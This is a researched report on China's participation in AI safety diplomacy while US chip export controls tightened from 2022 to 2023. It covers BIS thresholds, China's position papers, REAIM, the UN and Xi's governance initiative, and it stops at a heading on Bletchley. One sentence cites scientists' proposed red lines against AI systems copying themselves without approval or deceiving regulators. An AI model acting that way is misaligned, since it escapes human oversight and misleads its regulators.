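# China's participation in international AI safety efforts during the tightening of US chip controls, 2022–2025

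## US chip controls and the forms of Chinese engagement on AI safety

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI systems, and of the machines that make those chips. Over the same period, China has taken part in much of the new diplomacy on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or loss of control. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists the main occasions. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a British-hosted summit in 2023. In 2024 it backed a US-led resolution on AI at the United Nations, held talks with the US government in Geneva, and agreed with Washington that AI should not control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It did not join the governments' statement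 at that year's summit in Seoul. In July 2025 it released a global action plan in Shanghai and proposed a new international AI organisation headquartered there.

The chip rules may have made China pull back from international AI safety efforts, had little effect on its participation, or pushed it towards forums of its own choosing. Determining which happened requires comparing each Chinese move with the rules in force at the time, and some knowledge of how the rules work and who speaks for China abroad.

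### How a US chip control works

The legal basis for the US chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and technology, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on why the item is listed and where it is going, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

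When an export requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts from refusal. Some lawyers regard this as effectively barring the sale, although the exporter can still apply. Under "case-by-case" review, the exporter has a real chance of approval. Washington can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing which goods it controls. It did so in January 2026, when BIS moved the H200, a powerful AI chip from the US company Nvidia, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers.

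Chips above a performance threshold need an export licence. The October 2022 threshold combined processing performance with interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded it, so the company made the A800 and H800 for China, reducing the bandwidth from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A year later BIS dropped the bandwidth test. Under the rules in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", roughly its processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. Companies can design chips to fall just below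 a published threshold, which is one reason the US has tightened the controls in stages.

The Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by product. It names foreign organisations that BIS and its partner departments consider, on specific evidence, to be involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or at serious risk of becoming so. Anyone sending them controlled US goods needs a licence. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) explains that a committee drawn from several departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only unanimously. The list has traditionally covered only the organisations it names. After the Chinese telecoms company Huawei sold its phone brand Honor in 2020, Honor was no longer subject to the restrictions on Huawei and resumed buying US technology.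 Digital Policy Alert's *BIS amendment to the Entity List in the Export Administration Regulations* records that BIS added the AI developer Zhipu in January 2025. Zhipu had signed voluntary safety pledges at the Seoul summit eight months earlier.

US chip controls depend on US law applying to goods made abroad, because Nvidia's chips are manufactured in Taiwan. A foreign-made product falls under US control if it contains more than a minimal share of US content. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also fall under US control if its maker used US technology, software or equipment to produce it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a case in which BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million in June 2026 over sensors and software that its German subsidiaries had supplied to Huawei. Although the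 goods were German, important equipment in the plants derived from US technology.

The US says its chip controls are meant to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair its effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). China's standing objection, which its officials raised in Geneva, is that the controls amount to "restrictions and repression" of China in the field of AI (quoted in Mishra, *From Competition to Cooperation*, 2024).

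The US and Chinese positions are closer than they look. In BIS's press release for the first round of controls, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials cited weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) notes that at a public briefing six days later, BIS tied the same rules to the aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. That aim is close to what Chinese officials mean by containment, and much of the dispute seems to be about whether it is legitimate. Anti-containment language, which objects to other states blocking China's technological development, appears throughout Chinese statements on AI, whether or not they name the United States.

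### The control rounds, October 2022 to December 2025

Dating a round of chip controls takes care because its announcement, legal effect and enforcement can be months apart. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to stop China from obtaining computing power through third countries, took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the new administration announced the rule's withdrawal in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, applied for only six weeks, by the dates in Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates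 Rule Expansion*. President Trump announced his decision to allow H200 sales on 8 December 2025, but it became a BIS rule only on 15 January 2026, as JD Supra reports. The announcement date usually matters most for comparison with diplomacy, because the other government reacts to the announcement.

| Date | Change | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools for China | Tightened | BIS |
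| January 2023 | BIS extends the same limits to Macau | Tightened | Congressional Research Service |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS redraws the chip threshold and covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms | Tightened | BIS |
| April 2024 | BIS corrects and clarifies the October 2023 rules | Little change | BIS |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more tools, and lists 140 organisations | Tightened | BIS |
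| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due later | Tightened | Covington |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS requires chip factories to vet designs and customers, and lists more firms | Tightened | BIS |
| March 2025 | BIS lists 42 more Chinese organisations | Tightened | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tightened | Miller & Chevalier |
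| 13 May 2025 | BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule but warns against using Huawei's AI chips | Both | BIS |
| Late May 2025 | BIS requires licences for chip-design software | Tightened | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2025 | BIS lifts the requirement for chip-design software | Loosened | Congressional Research Service |
| August 2025 | BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308, with 15% of proceeds for the US government | Loosened | Congressional Research Service |
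| September 2025 | BIS lists 23 more Chinese organisations and ends easier shipping to Korean-owned plants in China | Tightened | Congressional Research Service |
| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule takes effect | Tightened | Squire Patton Boggs |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Loosened | Squire Patton Boggs |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales to China for a 25% fee | Loosened | JD Supra |

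US chip controls tightened almost uniformly until the spring of 2025. After that, tightening and loosening alternated, and some of the loosening was clearly part of a trade bargain. In July, BIS lifted restrictions on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) treats the November suspension of the affiliates rule as a key US concession in that autumn's trade truce. According to the Congressional Research Service, former US officials objected that Washington had previously refused to negotiate over export controls at all. For most of the period, then, China had little prospect of gaining access to chips through good conduct in any forum, and when chips did become negotiable, the bargaining took place in trade talks.

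The US has continued to alternate between easing and tightening its controls. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Ten days later it began requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

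### Who speaks for China, and where

Three ministries matter most. The foreign ministry announces China's positions on AI diplomacy and leads talks with other governments. The science ministry oversees research policy and is closer to the technical questions. The commerce ministry speaks on trade, including export controls. For example, it announced a further two-month pause in China's own controls on 16 US organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

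At the US-China talks in Geneva, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, supported by the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. The US team came from the National Security Council and the State Department and included senior officials for AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* interprets the Chinese foreign ministry's lead role as a sign that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington. That reading is plausible, though a foreign ministry would probably lead a first meeting of this kind anyway.

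China has answered chip controls with its own export limits on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, and with antitrust action against Nvidia. The commerce ministry and the market regulator handle these measures. Because of this division of labour, China may have retaliated through these agencies even if its delegation is polite at an AI summit soon after a new round of controls.

The forums differ mainly in who sets the terms. In bilateral talks, such as the Geneva dialogue or meetings of the two presidents, Washington and Beijing settle the agenda. At invited summits, such as Bletchley and Seoul, the host government chooses the guests and steers the text. At the UN, every member state can propose resolutions and vote on them, which suits China because it can count on wide support among developing nations. According to Mishra, more than 120 members, including the United States, backed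 China's 2024 resolution. China also hosts its own meetings, most notably the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai.

The remaining form of engagement is unofficial dialogue. Diplomats call these dialogues "Track 2" when no participant holds government office, and "Track 1.5" when officials join informally. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows AI safety in China, counted eight such dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024. The best known, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together scientists from China and the West. Its Beijing statement proposed "red lines" that AI systems should never cross, including copying themselves without human approval and deceiving regulators. The scientists could go further than their governments partly because their proposals were not binding.

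### Five yardsticks for Chinese participation

Events as different as a presidential meeting and a UN vote need common measures if they are to show a trend. Five will serve:

- Attendance: whether a Chinese government delegation took part. Absence counts against China only where it could have come. The G7's Hiroshima process on AI, for instance, was for Western-allied countries.
- Rank: how senior the leading Chinese representative was, from the president down through ministers and vice-ministers to heads of department.
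- Commitment: what China undertook. At the low end is a readout, a government's own published summary of a closed meeting, which binds no one. Above that come a shared statement of principles, a promise of some particular act, and joint work.
- Continuity: whether the same channel met again or produced further work. An expressed wish to meet again does not count as a meeting.
- Control of the venue: who chose the participants, set the agenda and wrote the first draft.

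These measures can conflict. Presidents may agree on a single sentence with nobody to follow it up, while a long-running working group of mid-level officials may never make the news. Venue is especially hard to interpret because a government that is active in forums it controls may be expanding its engagement or replacing one kind with another, and only its record in other forums can show which.

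The commitment measure does not distinguish between kinds of engagement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) separates "coordination", in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, from "collaboration", in which they pursue a goal together. It gives the examples of a ministerial statement from Seoul that 27 countries and the European Union signed, for coordination, and a joint testing exercise by the US and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that examine advanced models, for collaboration.

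Signing a declaration is easy and reveals almost nothing, whereas a sustained technical exchange requires each side to show the other how it works. Bucknall and colleagues give three reasons why rivals hesitate to do this. Safety research can also make systems more capable, and may help the rival more than oneself. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, can expose secret information. Building systems jointly gives a hostile partner a chance to plant a hidden flaw. The first two concerns are very close to the reasons for the chip controls themselves, so one would expect the controls to discourage joint testing far more than declarations. If China signs a declaration in the weeks after new controls, that is therefore weak evidence that the controls did not harm cooperation.

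Exchanges between rivals are still possible. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the designs revealed little else. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared safety protocols and methods for verifying AI agreements might allow similar exchanges today. So far the two governments have worked together much less than their researchers have. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017.

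## The October 2022 chip rules and China's position paper on AI ethics

At the end of August 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful processors made by US chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Fortune (2023) reports that Nvidia estimated $400 million in quarterly sales was at stake. Two weeks later Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies but now wanted the largest lead it could get. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the resulting rules as a new approach because earlier limits had mostly targeted particular companies, such as Huawei.

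### What the rules covered

The 7 October rules covered chips and the means of making them. Exporters needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or various items for its supercomputers. The rules also required licences for more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

The limits on manufacturing depended on what a Chinese factory produced. According to BIS's summary, suppliers needed a licence if the plant made logic chips, which do the calculating, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or more advanced. They also needed one if it made working memory of 18 nanometres or less, or storage memory with at least 128 layers. BIS would presume denial of licences for Chinese-owned plants and consider applications for multinationals' plants case by case. Americans also needed a licence to support production at such plants.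 The limits quickly hurt the Chinese industry. China's imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40 per cent in November, according to the journal, and many American engineers and executives in the industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work.

The limits on finished chips were easier to get around. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both:

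- Bandwidth: the chip could exchange data with other chips at a combined rate, in both directions, of 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Computing performance: the chip scored 4,800 or more when its speed, in trillions of operations a second, was multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on.

A chip performing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, the same as one performing 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. BIS used the highest figures a manufacturer advertised, and it counted a chip as reaching the bandwidth limit if the chip could be programmed to do so.

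The bandwidth threshold mattered because developers train large AI models on many chips at once. Slower links between the chips lengthen the training, as Nellis and Lee explain in a Reuters report on the H800. But the rule covered only chips that reached both the bandwidth and computing-power thresholds, so Nvidia could escape it by slowing a chip's links while keeping most of the chip's computing power.

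Nvidia's A800 and H800, its substitutes for the A100 and H100, stayed within the export limit. When the A800 appeared in November 2022, Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit, according to The Express Tribune. At least two big Chinese server makers were already offering it. The H800 followed in 2023, with about half the H100's transfer rate, according to a Chinese industry source cited by Asia Financial.

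Until BIS rewrote the thresholds in October 2023, Chinese AI developers could legally buy fairly close substitutes for the best American chips. The October 2022 rules did more immediate damage to China's chip factories than to its AI laboratories. If China's reaction in AI diplomacy was mild during that year, the modest effect on its AI developers could be part of the reason.

### China's replies on trade

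China's foreign ministry responded on 8 October, when the news agency AFP asked about the rules at a regular press conference. The spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls "to maintain its sci-tech hegemony" and would "only hurt and isolate itself". Her answer is one of about a dozen in the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022), and appears between answers on a school shooting in Thailand and a UN vote on Xinjiang.

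The commerce ministry followed with a statement two days later. *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022) reports that the ministry also attacked a second measure of 7 October, in which BIS had added 31 Chinese organisations to its Unverified List and removed nine. The list names foreign parties whose good faith US officials have been unable to check. The ministry welcomed the removals as proof that the two sides could solve such problems together, and urged Washington to drop the new restrictions.

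Neither ministry mentioned AI governance or threatened to withhold cooperation on it. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, written in the second week, called the overall response "surprisingly muted". It attributed this partly to timing, because the Communist Party was holding its national congress and nobody in China had an interest in publicising a setback to one of the Party's main goals. It also warned that the response might not stay muted.

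Xi Jinping himself raised the complaint with President Biden in Bali on 14 November, saying that "building walls and barriers" and cutting supply chains broke the principles of the market economy and undermined trade rules. On 12 December China requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The US trade representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the provisions that China cited, which come from four WTO agreements on trade in goods, services, investment measures and intellectual property.

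A request for consultations is only the first step in a long WTO procedure, as Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* points out. Washington replied that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO was not the place to discuss them, according to RTHK's *China starts WTO action against US chip curbs* (2022). That reply made further steps unlikely. USTR still lists the case as pending, and the last steps on its page are US replies in February 2023 to requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the consultations. The complaint put China's objection on record but had no visible effect on the rules.

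### The ethics paper and its 2021 predecessor

On 16 November 2022, two days after the Bali meeting and 40 days after the chip rules, China submitted a position paper on the ethics of AI to a UN meeting in Geneva. This was the annual meeting of parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. *China calls for strengthening AI ethical governance* (Global Times, 2022) reports that Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, presented the paper and that Mao Ning promoted it in Beijing the next day. Mao, who had denounced the chip rules in October, promised that China would "work with the international community" on the risks of AI.

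The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) recommends that all governments keep "worst-case scenarios" in mind, build an early warning system, and apply "tiered and categorized management", which means varying how strictly they regulate AI systems by type and risk. It recommends that they require developers to keep AI under human control at all times and to make it traceable, predictable and open to verification. It also recommends that governments have AI products evaluated before use and prepare emergency procedures in case a product causes harm. The paper calls for an international agreement on AI ethics that leaves room for national differences.

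Much of this resembles what Western governments and researchers proposed over the following years. But the paper does not define its risk tiers, name any capability that should trigger action, suggest how one country could check on another, or commit China to anything specific.

The best comparison for judging whether the chip rules changed China's position is with the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), published ten months before the rules.

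| Subject | December 2021: military AI | November 2022: AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Weapons under human control, with efforts to let people suspend them at any time | AI always under human control |
| Risk tiers | "Tiered and categorized regulation" | "Tiered and categorized management" |
| Haste | Avoid premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences | The same, in almost identical words |
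| Preparing for harm | Research on potential risks, steps against proliferation | Worst-case scenarios, early warning, emergency procedures |
| Checks on systems | Assessment of security, training for operators | Ethics reviews, evaluation before use, traceable and verifiable systems |
| Restraint between powers | Major countries should not seek "absolute military advantage" | No equivalent |
| International rules | A universal regime and norms based on broad consensus | A widely accepted framework, standards and norms |

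The main safety ideas predate the chip rules. The 2022 paper refers to the earlier one and extends its approach from weapons to AI as a whole, which explains most of the differences between them. The 2022 paper also adds worst-case planning and early warning, but nothing in these additions suggests a response to export controls. Both papers object to barriers against other countries' technological progress, so that grievance also predates the October rules.

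Forty days is a short time for a government to draft and clear such a document, and much of the November paper was probably ready before BIS acted. It is therefore limited evidence of how China responded to the controls, though its submission shows that China saw no reason to hold it back. In *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022), published a week later, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, praised the paper as a call for global consensus.

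### The Hague and the Security Council

China's next two moves are better evidence because it made both well after the rules. On 15 and 16 February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first international summit on military AI (REAIM) in The Hague. About 2,000 people attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). China and the United States both endorsed the closing statement. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while Reuters put the number above 60.

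The REAIM (2023) statement has 25 points. Its signatories promise to work to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use military AI, and stress the need for safeguards and human oversight. They acknowledge that they cannot foresee all the consequences of military AI. In one point, they warn against adopting AI before enough testing, but also against adopting it too late and falling behind militarily. Most of the other points encourage research, training and the exchange of good practice.

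The statement committed China to very little. Sterling (2023) reports in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* that human rights experts and academics criticized it for not being legally binding and for failing to address AI-guided drones, weapons that could kill without human intervention, or the danger that AI might escalate a conflict. The preamble does name unintended escalation as a concern, but none of the 25 points offers a way to prevent it.

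The Netherlands, which hosted the summit, is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. By December 2022 the Dutch government had reportedly agreed to join the US effort with export controls of its own. China still attended the summit two months later and signed, though it also recommended doing this work through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. But China declined to sign the statement at the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*.

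On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first meeting on AI, which Britain convened and its foreign secretary chaired. Reuters' *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* reports that China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and argued that the UN should have the central role in coordinating principles for it. China Daily (2023) reports that Zhang set out five principles for governing AI, and lists the outside experts who briefed the Council as Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi.

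Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, again gave ethics, safety and human control a prominent place. The speech gave more space to equal access for developing countries than the 2021 paper did, and it proposed a Security Council study of AI's effects in armed conflict. China's presence proves little because it holds a permanent seat on the Council, but its decision to repeat its safety proposals and suggest further work is somewhat stronger evidence of engagement.

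### Pace, and the lack of anything to leave

The chip rules did not slow China's output of proposals either. *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' dated list of its main documents on AI, includes the ethics paper in November 2022, eleven months after the military paper. The next entry came another eleven months later, in October 2023, followed by two documents in 2024 and three in 2025.

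Interest in AI governance rose everywhere in 2023, largely because of generative AI, which produces text and images. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, said he was "shocked and impressed" by it. A government that wanted a say in the new AI rules had good reason to publish more, regardless of its chip supply, so the later increase in China's publications should not be credited to the chip rules.

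The calm after October 2022 is also hard to interpret because AI safety diplomacy was so new that China had little to leave, even if it had wanted to punish Washington that way. When BIS issued the first rules, governments had not yet held a summit on AI safety or on military AI, and the Security Council had never debated AI. Britain launched the Bletchley process, the series of summits on the safety of advanced AI, only in 2023. There were UN talks on weapons, where China already had a seat and its own agenda, and unofficial meetings of scholars.

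Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that US policy on AI and China "has blocked" progress towards an international safety regime. This claim is hard to test for the first round of controls, since no such regime existed to be blocked. Triolo also credits the Bletchley process with much progress over 18 months, all while chip controls were in force. His argument may be stronger for efforts that never began, such as joint technical work between the two governments, but the events of these months cannot show whether it is. China first had a real chance to refuse a government summit on advanced AI safety when Britain invited it to Bletchley Park for November 2023, and BIS had tightened the rules again by the time the delegates arrived.

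## The October 2023 chip rules, Xi's AI governance initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

On 17 October 2023 BIS tightened its limits on AI chips for China. The next morning Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, and on 1 November China signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain alongside the United States. The new rules threatened Chinese AI developers much more directly than the 2022 rules had, so China came to Bletchley with a stronger grievance.

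### The new test for chips

Nvidia and other companies had avoided the 2022 rules by selling China chips with slower links but the same peak performance, as Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023) explains. Nvidia's A800 became a top seller in China, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. In the October 2023 rule, BIS concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

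BIS therefore dropped bandwidth from the test. It kept the performance limit of 4,800 and named the score "total processing performance". Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The A800 has the same computing performance, so it gets the same score despite its slower links. The H800 scores more than three times the limit.

A Chinese company could still get round the rules by buying a larger number of smaller chips, each scoring below 4,800, and connecting them. BIS responded with a second measure, "performance density", which divides a chip's total processing performance by the area of its logic circuits in square millimetres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes density as a rough proxy for how advanced a chip is, because newer designs fit more computing into less silicon.

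A data-centre chip with a performance score of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its performance density is 5.92 or more. A chip scoring 4,000 therefore needs one if its logic area is about 676 square millimetres or less (4,000 ÷ 5.92). A manufacturer could avoid the limit only by spreading the same computing power over more silicon. CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the performance limit to 1,600, but that without a density test this would have caught discontinued products and ordinary gaming chips.

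| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

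After an exporter gives notice, the US government has 25 days to let the sale proceed or require a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Chips not designed or marketed for data centres qualify for this lighter process even when they score above 4,800. In a filing on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) listed seven of its products covered by the rules, including the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

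Rhodium Group's *All In* interpreted the package as a warning to chip companies not to bother designing powerful chips for China, because "the rules will catch up". Nvidia still designed the H20 for China. It scored about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9, just low enough to avoid even the notice requirement. Rhodium's prediction came true for the H20 only in April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for it.

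### More countries, and China's own chip designers

The new rules extended the chip limits beyond China and Macau to another 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, by CSET's count. BIS worried that Chinese buyers would obtain chips through third countries. It would presume denial of license applications for countries under a US arms embargo and approval for the others, unless the buyer was headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

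BIS also applied the controls to Chinese companies' operations abroad. An exporter now needed a licence to send a controlled chip to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chip was going. CSET gives the example of an H100 for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany, which BIS would consider case by case. According to CSET, BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent evasion. But Chinese companies could still rent computing power from foreign cloud providers. BIS asked for public comments on that gap but did not close it.

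The rules also affected China's attempts to make substitutes. BIS added 13 entities belonging to two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, to the Entity List, citing their work on advanced computing chips (Federal Register, 2023). Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, now needed a licence to supply these entities, even from outside the United States. A separate rule restricted more types of chipmaking equipment.

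The listings took effect on 17 October and most of the other changes on 17 November. But US officials told Nvidia on 23 October that the limits on its main AI chips applied immediately, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. The restriction on the A800 and H800 was therefore already in force when the Bletchley summit opened nine days later.

The October 2023 rules also restricted the close substitutes that may have softened China's reaction in 2022. But the immediate damage was limited because Chinese companies had stockpiled imported chips, which CSET expected them to rely on for a time.

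BIS also described its target more precisely than before. It wanted to deny China the chips to train "frontier" AI models, the most capable ones, which it thought had the greatest potential for use in advanced warfare. The British summit was about the dangers of the same class of models. The US government was trying to prevent China from building frontier models while preparing to discuss the risks of such models with Chinese officials.

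### What the Initiative proposed

Xi announced the 2023 Initiative on the morning of 18 October, in his keynote at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The forum promotes the Belt and Road Initiative, China's ten-year-old programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that delegates from 151 countries had registered (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 19, 2023*, 2023). Many represented developing countries, the main audience for much of what Xi proposed.

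The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is short and covers everything from privacy to terrorism. Four proposals matter most here:

- Testing by risk: governments should promote a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, and regulate different categories of AI differently.
- Human control: developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. They should also make AI easier to explain and predict.
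- Equal rights: every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. Countries should share knowledge and release AI technology under open-source terms, which let others use and change it freely.
- A UN body: China supports discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI.

The first two proposals largely repeat China's November 2022 position paper on AI ethics. The other two reflect later developments in Chinese policy. The ethics paper sought an international agreement on AI, and China now also supported talks on an institution. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, so the idea was neither new nor distinctively Chinese.

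The safety proposals were vague. They did not define a high-risk system, and China did not offer to submit its own models to outside testing. Naoko Eto, a China specialist at a Japanese research institute, found the document short and lacking in depth. Eto argues in *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* that China was presenting itself as a spokesman for developing countries even though it has some of the world's most advanced technology. The proposal on equal rights supports that interpretation. It appeals to governments with few AI chips of their own and gives China a principle to use against export controls.

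### Whether the Initiative answered the chip rules

The Initiative came one day after the chip rules, so it was easy to see as China's reply. International Business Times reported the two together and noted the one-day gap. Some of the Initiative's wording also fits this reading, since it opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

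The timing is a good reason to doubt that Xi's initiative was a response to the chip rules. *Biden's chip war against China is ramping up with new restrictions* (Boak, 2023) reported the rules at 9.30 a.m. on 17 October in Washington, which was 9.30 p.m. in Beijing. Xi spoke the next morning. Chinese officials could have changed a sentence overnight, but they could hardly have drafted and approved a head of state's global initiative in about twelve hours.

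The Initiative was also part of a series. Xi had launched the Global Development Initiative in 2021, the Global Security Initiative in 2022 and the Global Civilization Initiative in March 2023, and Eto notes that he announced all of them himself at international conferences. The foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), dated 18 October, presented the AI plan as part of the same effort. Its summary of the core components left out the clause on supply chains, which would be strange if the Initiative had been a response to new chip controls.

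China's commerce ministry responded directly that day. It called the controls "improper" and promised "all necessary measures" to protect China's interests, according to Fortune's *China protests Biden’s ‘improper’ new chip controls* (2023). It also accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and of "unilateral bullying", China Daily reported. The foreign ministry had reacted similarly to the first round of controls, accusing the United States of trying to "wantonly block and hobble" Chinese companies (UPI, 2022). In its AI papers, China had objected to technological barriers as early as 2021.

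The Initiative was probably a reply to US chip-control policy as a whole, and its timing, so close to the rules of 17 October, was probably a coincidence. China had been under chip controls for a year, and rumours of a second round had been circulating since at least July, according to CSIS. In August, Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had agreed with Chinese officials to exchange information about export controls, though a US official told the Associated Press that the two sides had not discussed the new thresholds. Chinese officials therefore had good reason to expect tighter rules and to include a general objection to them in the Initiative.

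The British summit was at least as important a reason for China to publish its position when it did. The G7, a group of rich democracies, was also preparing a statement on AI for the end of October, and Eto thinks China's leaders saw AI rule-making as a competition in itself. China quickly promoted its own version. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) asked the UN to circulate the Initiative to all members of the General Assembly.

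### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley

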